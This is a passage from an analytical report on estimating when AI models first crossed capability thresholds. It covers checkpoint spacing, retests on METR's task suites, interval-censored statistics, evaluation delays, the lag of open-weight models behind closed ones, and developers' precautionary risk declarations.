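The order is clear in both models, but the size of the factor is uncertain. The factor has no upper limit for OLMoE because the model's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already had the copying heads.

Xu also describes the rise of attention sinks as sharp in OLMo and gradual in OLMoE. In OLMo, their share of heads rose from 7% to 70% between neighboring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens, an average of 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. In OLMoE, it rose from 3.5% to 42% between 20 and 104 billion tokens, an average of 0.46 points per billion. These average rates are nearly equal, but the rise in OLMo looks sharper on the logarithmic scale that Xu uses. Xu cautions that the true change could be sharper or smoother than the checkpoints show.

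Xu also cautions that copying heads and the first attention sinks, which both appear in Pythia 1B at about 6 billion tokens, may be two separate changes, because the previous checkpoint Xu tested was at about 1 billion. Pythia has public checkpoints between these two points, at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Xu used the step 1,000 checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, in a separate check of the scoring method. At least one head there had a copying score of 125, well above the cutoff of 50, so copying heads had begun to form by then. Testing both checkpoints for attention sinks would help to show which change came first.

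Training methods can shift a crossing date without much effect on what a model has learned. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the readout, the matrix that turns a model's internal state into scores for possible next tokens. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the researchers applied the final checkpoint's readout to the same internal state, "are" scored higher than "is".

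He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the gap between what the model encoded and what its outputs showed closed sooner, but the model's final loss hardly changed. A model trained with one recipe may therefore pass a threshold earlier than a model trained with another mainly because its readout learned faster. For a threshold defined by performance, the right date is still when the model produced the correct output, but the model may have learned the information earlier.

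### Saving more checkpoints where change is likely

Developers can avoid many of these problems by saving more checkpoints around the expected crossing. Baherwani and colleagues tested for abilities every ten steps in runs they trained themselves, to see whether a short period of training on artificial data made abilities appear sooner in later training on ordinary text. One version of that data had 164 million tokens, equivalent to only 78 Pythia steps, and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart could not have shown whether abilities appeared more than 78 steps sooner. Some abilities did appear earlier even counting the extra tokens, but the evidence is weak because there were only four seeds.

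Saving a checkpoint every ten steps throughout a large run would take a lot of storage. A team could use less with a rolling store, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps, keeping only the latest 20, and running a quick test every 1,000 steps. If the model fails one test and passes the next, it crossed the threshold during the steps those 20 checkpoints cover, and five more tests narrow the crossing to 50 steps. Otherwise, the team can delete the checkpoints.

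An early sign of the ability could show when to start saving checkpoints more often. In all 30 of Howe's runs, a simpler attention pattern formed before the model learned to copy, with a median lead of 975 steps. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long. In a second artificial language, the same pattern appeared in all ten runs that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. Such a false alarm would only use extra storage here, but Howe concedes that most worrying capabilities have no known early sign.

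Researchers may be able to fill a gap between checkpoints after training has ended. Biderman and colleagues released the tools to reconstruct the exact text used at every step, and they retrained the last 7% and 21% of some runs with altered text. Researchers could likewise restart a run from step 512 and save more checkpoints before step 1,000, if they have the optimizer's saved state as well as the weights. Small differences in hardware could make the new run diverge from the original, so researchers should at least check that it reproduces the original results at step 1,000.

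### Retesting released models

Released models are also saved copies, so evaluators can narrow an interval years later by testing the ones they skipped. If seven untested releases lie between a fail and a pass, binary search takes three tests to find the first model that passes. This assumes that each release is at least as capable as the one before, which is doubtful when a developer also releases smaller, cheaper models.

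When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it retested older models. The retests changed the estimated date when public models first reached a two-hour time horizon. The results for five models from 2025 follow, in order of release.

| Model | 50% time horizon, old suite | 50% time horizon, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min |
| Grok 4 | 109 min | not retested |
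| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 min | not retested |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |

GPT-5, released on August 7, was the first model above 120 minutes on the old suite, but on the new suite the first was o3, released almost four months earlier on April 16. However, o3 exceeds the threshold by only one minute, and its 95% interval runs from 74 to 201 minutes. In a separate comparison on the new tasks, METR measured o3 at 119 minutes with its new testing software and 116 with its old software, both just below the threshold. METR's March correction could also put o3 below it.

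If o3 did fall short, Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 may have been the first to cross the threshold. Their estimated horizons would need to be only 10% and 5% longer, respectively, on the new suite than on the old one, and the new suite raised the estimates by 7% to 55% for the five 2025 models that METR lists with results on both. Settling this would require testing Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the new tasks.

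A new suite also changes the threshold, because a two-hour time horizon on one set of tasks isn't quite the same ability as a two-hour horizon on another. Mixing old and new results can therefore distort growth rates. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon doubled every 188 days on the old suite and every 148 days on the new one. Combining the old result for GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 gives 165 days, which matches neither suite's rate. METR had to combine the two suites for its longest trend because it has no results on the new suite for models from before 2023.

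### Retired models, changed tools and leaked questions

METR retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been so far behind the frontier at release that new results would have barely changed the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. METR ran the new tasks on one version of GPT-4 and on o1-preview before OpenAI withdrew them. Developers usually announce withdrawals in advance, so evaluators can test a model that may matter later before it becomes unavailable.

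When an older AI model is no longer available, full records of its past attempts can partly substitute for access to it. METR's data lists each attempt as a pass or a fail on a task of known length, so researchers can still fit a new statistical model to the results. They can't use the records to learn how the AI model would have done on tasks it was never given.

Retesting a model that is still available can give a different result if the testing software differs. METR compared its old software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, using the old tasks. With Inspect, GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78 minutes. Both models had significantly higher task scores with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts happened to suit them. By these estimates, o3 crosses a 90-minute threshold on Vivaria but not on Inspect.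 Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with Inspect, though the difference in its task scores wasn't statistically significant.

Software that helps models use tools and manage long tasks has also improved, so a retest can give an old model help that didn't exist when it came out. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR ran most models in its original data with one standard agent program, which it changed slightly for o1 and o1-preview. METR now chooses a program for each model after a trial on a small set of tasks. The options include Claude Code and Codex, which are coding tools made by model developers.

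A model from 2024 might fail a test with its original tools but pass with tools from 2026. Its weights were good enough in 2024, but the tools needed to pass didn't exist until 2026. The 2024 date matters to anyone worried about stolen or openly released weights, which people can combine with better tools later. The 2026 date better reflects when users could do the task. To compare the models themselves, evaluators should give all of them the same tools, though a tool designed for newer models may still put older ones at a disadvantage.

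Leaked test questions mostly affect newer models. A model that finished training before a test was written can't have memorized the answers, even if they have since leaked. A later model may have been trained on them and pass for that reason, which would make progress between the two models look faster than it was. Leaks can still affect an older model's score if a retest gives it web access, because it can then look up the answers, or if the developer has updated the model under the same name.

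Fresh, private questions reduce the problem, but each test can expose them. To run its private tasks on an open model, METR needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and doesn't retain the data. If it can't find one, the model may go untested even though its weights are freely available.

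## Comparing developers evaluated on different schedules

Retests allow a fair comparison of developers, but only for the models that someone has retested. Most comparisons use each developer's existing test dates, so a difference in schedules can be mistaken for a lead in capabilities.

Suppose developers X and Y cross a threshold on the same day, and evaluators test X every month and Y every six months. First passes come half a gap late on average, so X's is half a month late and Y's is three months late. X seems to lead by 2.5 months. For any two schedules,

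apparent lead of X = true lead of X + (mean delay of Y − mean delay of X).

Even if Y had crossed two months before X, X would appear half a month ahead on average. Individual comparisons vary widely around these averages. When both cross on the same day, the apparent lead ranges from six months for X to one month for Y, and X passes first in 11 cases out of 12 if the two schedules are unrelated.

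A change of schedule can also make Y appear to catch up. If evaluators start testing Y every month too, X's apparent 2.5-month lead disappears without any change in either developer's models. Using midpoints removes the false lead on average.

### Trials whose arms follow different schedules

*The Statistical Evaluation of Treatment and Outcomes*, a guide to trials in head and neck cancer, recommends the same scan schedule for every group in a trial. This is hard to arrange when the treatments require different timetables, as in trials that compare surgery with radiotherapy or chemotherapy with a targeted drug. As a fallback, the guide suggests assigning each progression to a set date, such as the next planned visit.

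For X and Y, that would mean dating each crossing to the next day when both were tested. If X passes in month 5 and Y in month 6, both crossings are dated to month 6. This removes the false lead, but it can also hide a true lead of several months.

Developers are more like patients in separate trials than patients in the same trial, because nobody coordinates their test schedules. *Assessment-schedule matching in unanchored indirect treatment comparisons of progression-free survival* (Kapetanakis, Prawitz and Schlichting, 2019) addresses comparisons between cancer studies with different scanning schedules. As the title suggests, it corrects for the difference by matching the schedules. An AI analyst could do this by using only those of X's monthly tests that fall on Y's test dates. Methods that work with intervals don't need this step, and they keep the information from X's other tests.

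Different schedules don't always bias a comparison much. *Impact of flexible assessment schedules on treatment effect bias* simulated trials in metastatic breast cancer with scans every 12 weeks, give or take one to four weeks. It found only a small bias even in the worst case, where scan frequency differed systematically between the two arms. If one arm had scans every 8 weeks and the other every 16, the mean delays in detecting progression would differ by only four weeks, which matters little if most patients go a year without progression.

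A difference in scan schedules matters much more when progression comes quickly. Some trials of targeted cancer drugs use each patient as their own control, dividing the time without progression on the new drug by the time on the previous one. Samaille and colleagues note that median times on the new drug in such trials were only 2.0 to 3.7 months, and they insist that scans follow the same schedule for both treatments. Suppose a patient's cancer takes two months to progress on either drug. With monthly scans on the old drug and scans every three months on the new one, the average recorded times would be about 2.5 and 3.5 months, and the new drug would seem to hold off progression 40% longer. A developer that changes its testing schedule creates the same problem when analysts compare its new models with its old ones.

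### Testing whether two groups differ

Unequal schedules can also produce a statistically significant difference between groups that cross at the same rate. Suppose every member of two groups has a constant hazard of crossing of 0.1 per month, but one group is tested monthly and the other every six months. The average first pass comes at 10.5 months in the first group and 13.3 months in the second, so the first group seems to cross at a 27% higher rate. With about 140 subjects in each group, a standard comparison that treats these dates as exact would find a significant difference about half the time, instead of the intended 5%. Fay and Shih (2012), in *Weighted Logrank Tests for Interval Censored Data*, warn of this inflation of false positives when assessment times depend on treatment.

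When event dates are known exactly, the usual test is the logrank test. At each event date, it compares the number of events in a group with the number expected if both groups had the same hazard. Fay and Shaw's *Exact and Asymptotic Weighted Logrank Tests for Interval Censored Data* reviews versions for dates known only to within an interval and provides R software for them.

One simple version, related to the Wilcoxon rank test, fits a single Turnbull curve to all the subjects and gives each one the score

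S(L) + S(R) − 1.

Model lines that cross the threshold early get positive scores, and those that cross late get negative scores. For the five invented model lines, the scores are 2/3 for D, 1/2 for A, 0 for B, −1/2 for C and −2/3 for E.

Suppose D and A come from well-funded developers and the other three lines don't. The well-funded lines' scores add up to 7/6. We can compare this total with the totals for all ten possible pairs of lines. No other pair scores as high, and only C and E have a total as far below zero, so the two-sided p-value is 2/10. Five lines are too few for this test, since even the highest-scoring pair isn't close to significant.

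Shuffling the labels also assumes that either group could have had the other's test dates, which is false if one group is always tested monthly. Zhu, Yuen and colleagues (2008) point out that most tests for comparing interval-censored groups assume the groups' observation times have the same distribution, and that ignoring a difference can seriously overstate or understate the effect. Fay and Shih found one test that keeps its stated error rate in large samples even when schedules differ, as long as all the assessments fall on a limited number of dates. Evaluators could limit the dates by testing only at the end of each quarter, but there are too few frontier developers for a large sample.

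### Which line crossed first?

Two particular lines can be compared directly, without a group test. Line A crossed the threshold in the interval (2, 4] months and line B in (3, 6] months. A probably crossed first, but B could have crossed just after month 3 and A at month 4.

B can have crossed first only if both crossed between months 3 and 4. If each date is equally likely to fall anywhere in its interval, A crossed in that month with probability 1/2 and B with probability 1/3. Both crossed in that month with probability 1/6, and in that case either order is equally likely. B was therefore first with probability 1/12, and A with probability 11/12.

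The Turnbull weights also give a 1/6 chance that both crossed in that month. But the Turnbull estimator doesn't determine how dates are distributed within the month, so A's probability of being first could be anywhere from 5/6 to 1. The size of A's lead is less certain than its direction. The estimated lead is 1.5 months by midpoints and 2 months by first-pass dates, but A could have been almost 4 months ahead of B or almost a month behind.

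It is certain which of two lines crossed the threshold first only when one line's first pass comes no later than the other's last fail. Six of the ten pairs among the five lines meet this condition. The order is uncertain for D and A, A and B, B and C, and C and E.

Measurement error can also change the order of developers in real rankings. The next table shows when each developer first released a model scoring at least 155 on Epoch AI's index, based on the scores Epoch published with its May 2026 analysis of open models and, separately, on the scores it used in September.

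| Developer | By the May scores | By the September scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 5, 2026 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | December 11, 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Anthropic | February 5, 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | April 16, 2026 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Google DeepMind | February 19, 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | August 13, 2026 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Meta | April 8, 2026 (Muse Spark) | August 5, 2026 (Muse Spark 1.2) |

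OpenAI and Anthropic tied under the May scores, but OpenAI was 126 days ahead under the September scores. The same change in scores moved Google from two weeks behind OpenAI to eight months behind, and from ahead of Meta to just behind it. Yet the models that lost or gained a first crossing had their scores change by only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

The apparent speed at which Anthropic caught up is just as fragile. By the September scores, Anthropic reached 150 points 182 days after OpenAI, 155 points 126 days after, and 160 points 47 days after, but this steady narrowing depends on two near misses. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 150 by 0.03 points, and Opus 4.6 missed 155 by 0.02. Had they reached those levels, the lags would have been 109, 56 and 47 days, with hardly any narrowing between the last two. Anyone comparing developers this way should use many thresholds and repeat the calculation with scores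 drawn from the models' error ranges.

### The first crossing by anyone

For questions about danger, the order may matter less than when any developer first crossed. That date lies after the earliest last-fail date of any line and no later than the earliest first-pass date:

(min L, min R].

For the five lines, this interval is (0, 3]. Both ends come from line D, which passed its first test in month 3. Line A could still have crossed first if both lines crossed between months 2 and 3 and A did so before D. The chance of that is 1/12 if each line's crossing date is equally likely to fall anywhere in its interval.

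If D had also been tested in month 1 and failed, the interval for the first crossing by any developer would narrow to (1, 3]. But if there were a sixth developer whose models had never been tested, it could have crossed at any time since month 0, so the interval would widen back to (0, 3]. The upper bound would stay at month 3 because D had crossed by then.

A claim that no model could do something before a certain date needs a failed test from every developer that might have been ahead. Leaving out a developer far behind the frontier does little harm in practice, but the exclusion rests on a judgment about its models rather than a test result.

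### How long METR takes to publish

METR's update log, combined with release dates from Epoch AI, shows how long the public waited for some of the best-known measurements.

| Model | Released | METR published a time horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | same day |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 25 days |
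| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 36 days |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | February 4, 2026 | 55 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | February 3, 2026 | 77 days |

Google released Gemini 3 Pro six days before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, but METR published its result for Opus 4.5 more than six weeks before its result for Gemini 3 Pro. METR published its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro 55 days after release. The average delay was 66 days for the two Google models, compared with 20 days for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Dating capabilities by METR's announcements would therefore put Google about a month and a half further behind Anthropic than it was.

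Much of the variation probably comes from how early METR gets access. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects public statements about this, though its details need some caution because an AI model did the research and a person checked only parts of it. METR worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini for about three weeks before their release. It received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the model came out, and its log dates the result within a day of release. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR did most of the work in a single week, and its log dates the result 39 days after release.

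Giving evaluators little time with a model can also make a test less sensitive. According to miclchen, UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

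Two developers tested every three months will still have different delays if one gets rushed tests that detect a crossing 60% of the time and the other gets thorough tests that detect it 90% of the time. By the formula for missed crossings, the extra wait is 2 months for the first developer and a third of a month for the second, which gives the second a false lead of 1.7 months.

METR's chart uses release dates, which avoids the publication delay but still doesn't account for the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If one developer releases models a month after finishing them and another waits four months, the chart puts the second developer three months too far behind the first in internal capability. Release dates are the right basis for comparing what the public could use, but not for judging which company is ahead.

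### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long developers can restrict access to a new capability. Published estimates of this lag differ by a factor of three.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
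| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

For its May 2026 figure, Epoch AI found the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open model. The time between the two dates is the lag for that day, and the average lag over the period was four months.

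"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch refits its index many times on resampled benchmark scores, and the open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of those refits. Noisier scores therefore make the lag look shorter. Under the stricter rule that the open model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months.

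Epoch also measured the gap in points, which doesn't require choosing a rule, and found that open models were 8 points behind on average. At the September trend of 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress. Epoch describes the gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

Epoch calculates the lag every day, so it keeps growing while nobody releases a better open model. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 points when it came out on April 20, 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on November 18, 2025, so under the strict rule K2.6 started at least five months behind. If no better open model had appeared by May 28, the lag would have grown to more than six months.

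*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on a discussion forum, sets thresholds on 17 benchmarks, mostly five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to reach each threshold and the first open one. For example, DeepSeek R1 reached several thresholds on January 20, 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached on September 12, 2024, a lag of 4.3 months.

They leave out thresholds that no open model has reached yet. This can make the lag look too short, because the thresholds that take longest to match are the most likely to be missing. Suppose open models have matched three thresholds after 3, 4 and 5 months, and two others have gone unmatched for 9 and 10 months so far. The completed lags average 4 months. But the two pending lags will be at least 9 and 10 months, so the average of all five is at least

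(3 + 4 + 5 + 9 + 10) / 5 = 6.2 months.

The pending lags are right-censored, and a Kaplan–Meier estimate can include them. It gives a median of 5 months instead of 4, with two-fifths of the thresholds still unmatched at 10 months.

The forum post argues that its estimate of the current gap avoids this bias. It dates each lag to the open model's release, so the lag measures the gap that the release closed. Pending thresholds don't belong in that measurement. The same rule applies to every past release, so releases are fairly comparable.

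The curve of completed lags doesn't show today's gap. If open developers stopped releasing models, no new lags would be completed and the curve would stay at its last value, while the real gap grew by a month every month. On any one benchmark, today's lag is the age of the lowest unmatched threshold. If the two pending thresholds in the example belong to the same benchmark, open models are now 10 months behind on it, regardless of the completed lags. The paper finds that the gap has been growing since early 2025, which makes the pending thresholds more important.

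Several problems push their estimate in the other direction. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so the first open model to cross a threshold may never have been tested. METR, whose time horizons are among the 17 benchmarks, has added no open model to its log since Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. A later open model may well have crossed some of the thresholds that look unmatched in its log. The estimate excludes data points where a missing model would probably have changed the lag much, but these exclusions were judgment calls, made mainly by Claude Opus 4.7.

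Testing closed models more often also gives them more chances to cross a threshold early through a lucky score. Evaluators often run private tests on open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. On two of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, some closed developers may have had an advantage because they had seen questions or received them during earlier tests.

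Even so, the difference between public and private benchmarks is probably real. The paper attributes it to open developers training on benchmark data or tuning their models to public tests. Epoch says its own figure may be too low for a similar reason. A lag of four months may be about right for published scores but too short for tasks that no developer has practiced on.

Estimates for cyber capabilities are closer together. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and like the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 came out 4.3 months after Opus 4.6 and 6.7 months after Opus 4.5, so AISI put the gap at four to seven months. It had previously estimated a gap of six to ten months from internal tests of earlier open models.

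CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but weaker than public closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8. That doesn't contradict AISI, since Opus 4.8 came out only 19 days before GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the October 2026 estimate, in which the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The tests and models differ, so the figures don't show whether the gap narrowed or widened between June and October.

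### Declared risk levels

A company may declare that a model has reached a risk level as a precaution, so the declaration isn't necessarily a first pass. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and treated it as High in cybersecurity without having established that it met the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, so GPT-5.2, released on December 11, 2025, can serve as the last fail.

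After the declaration, OpenAI no longer claims that its newest model is below the threshold, so the record of fails ends without a pass. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to find out whether the model needed them, so it may never record a proper pass.

The likelihood can allow for this. Let L be the last-fail date and P the date of the precautionary declaration. Let a be the chance that the company would make such a declaration if the line had crossed by P, and b the chance if it had not. The line then contributes

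a[S(L) − S(P)] + bS(P).

If b is zero, the declaration counts as an ordinary pass. If a and b are equal, the expression reduces to aS(L), and the line is right-censored at its last fail, as if the company had made no declaration. Real precautions fall between these two cases, because companies are more likely to take them when a model is close to the threshold or past it.

OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on September 1 that Astra met it. A model at the Critical level is presumably also past the High one, so September 1 is the latest possible date for both crossings. Without stronger evidence about a model in between, we can only place OpenAI's first crossing of High between December 11 and September 1, an interval of almost nine months. Counting the February precaution as a crossing would shorten the interval to eight weeks.

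This affects any estimate of how quickly one level follows another. The precautionary declaration of High came 208 days before the finding of Critical. Measuring to Astra's August declaration instead, which was also a precaution, gives 183 days. If GPT-5.3-Codex was below High and GPT-5.4 was the first model above it, the interval from GPT-5.4 to the September declaration was 180 days.

Anthropic's best-known declaration, in May 2025, was also a precaution. It released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. Eight weeks later, OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating ChatGPT agent as High in biological and chemical risk.

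Anthropic's threshold covers radiological and nuclear weapons and OpenAI's doesn't, so the eight weeks between their declarations can't be read as Anthropic's lead on a common threshold. The companies also ran different tests, and they may have acted at different levels of certainty. If one company declares a level when it sees a 10% chance that its model has crossed the threshold and another waits for 50%, the first will declare earlier even if their models are identical. Comparing either declaration with OpenAI's cyber ratings makes even less sense, because a model can be much stronger in one field than in the other.

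An outside test of both companies' models avoids most of these problems. On AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview's first result, and the public learned of the two models 16 days apart.
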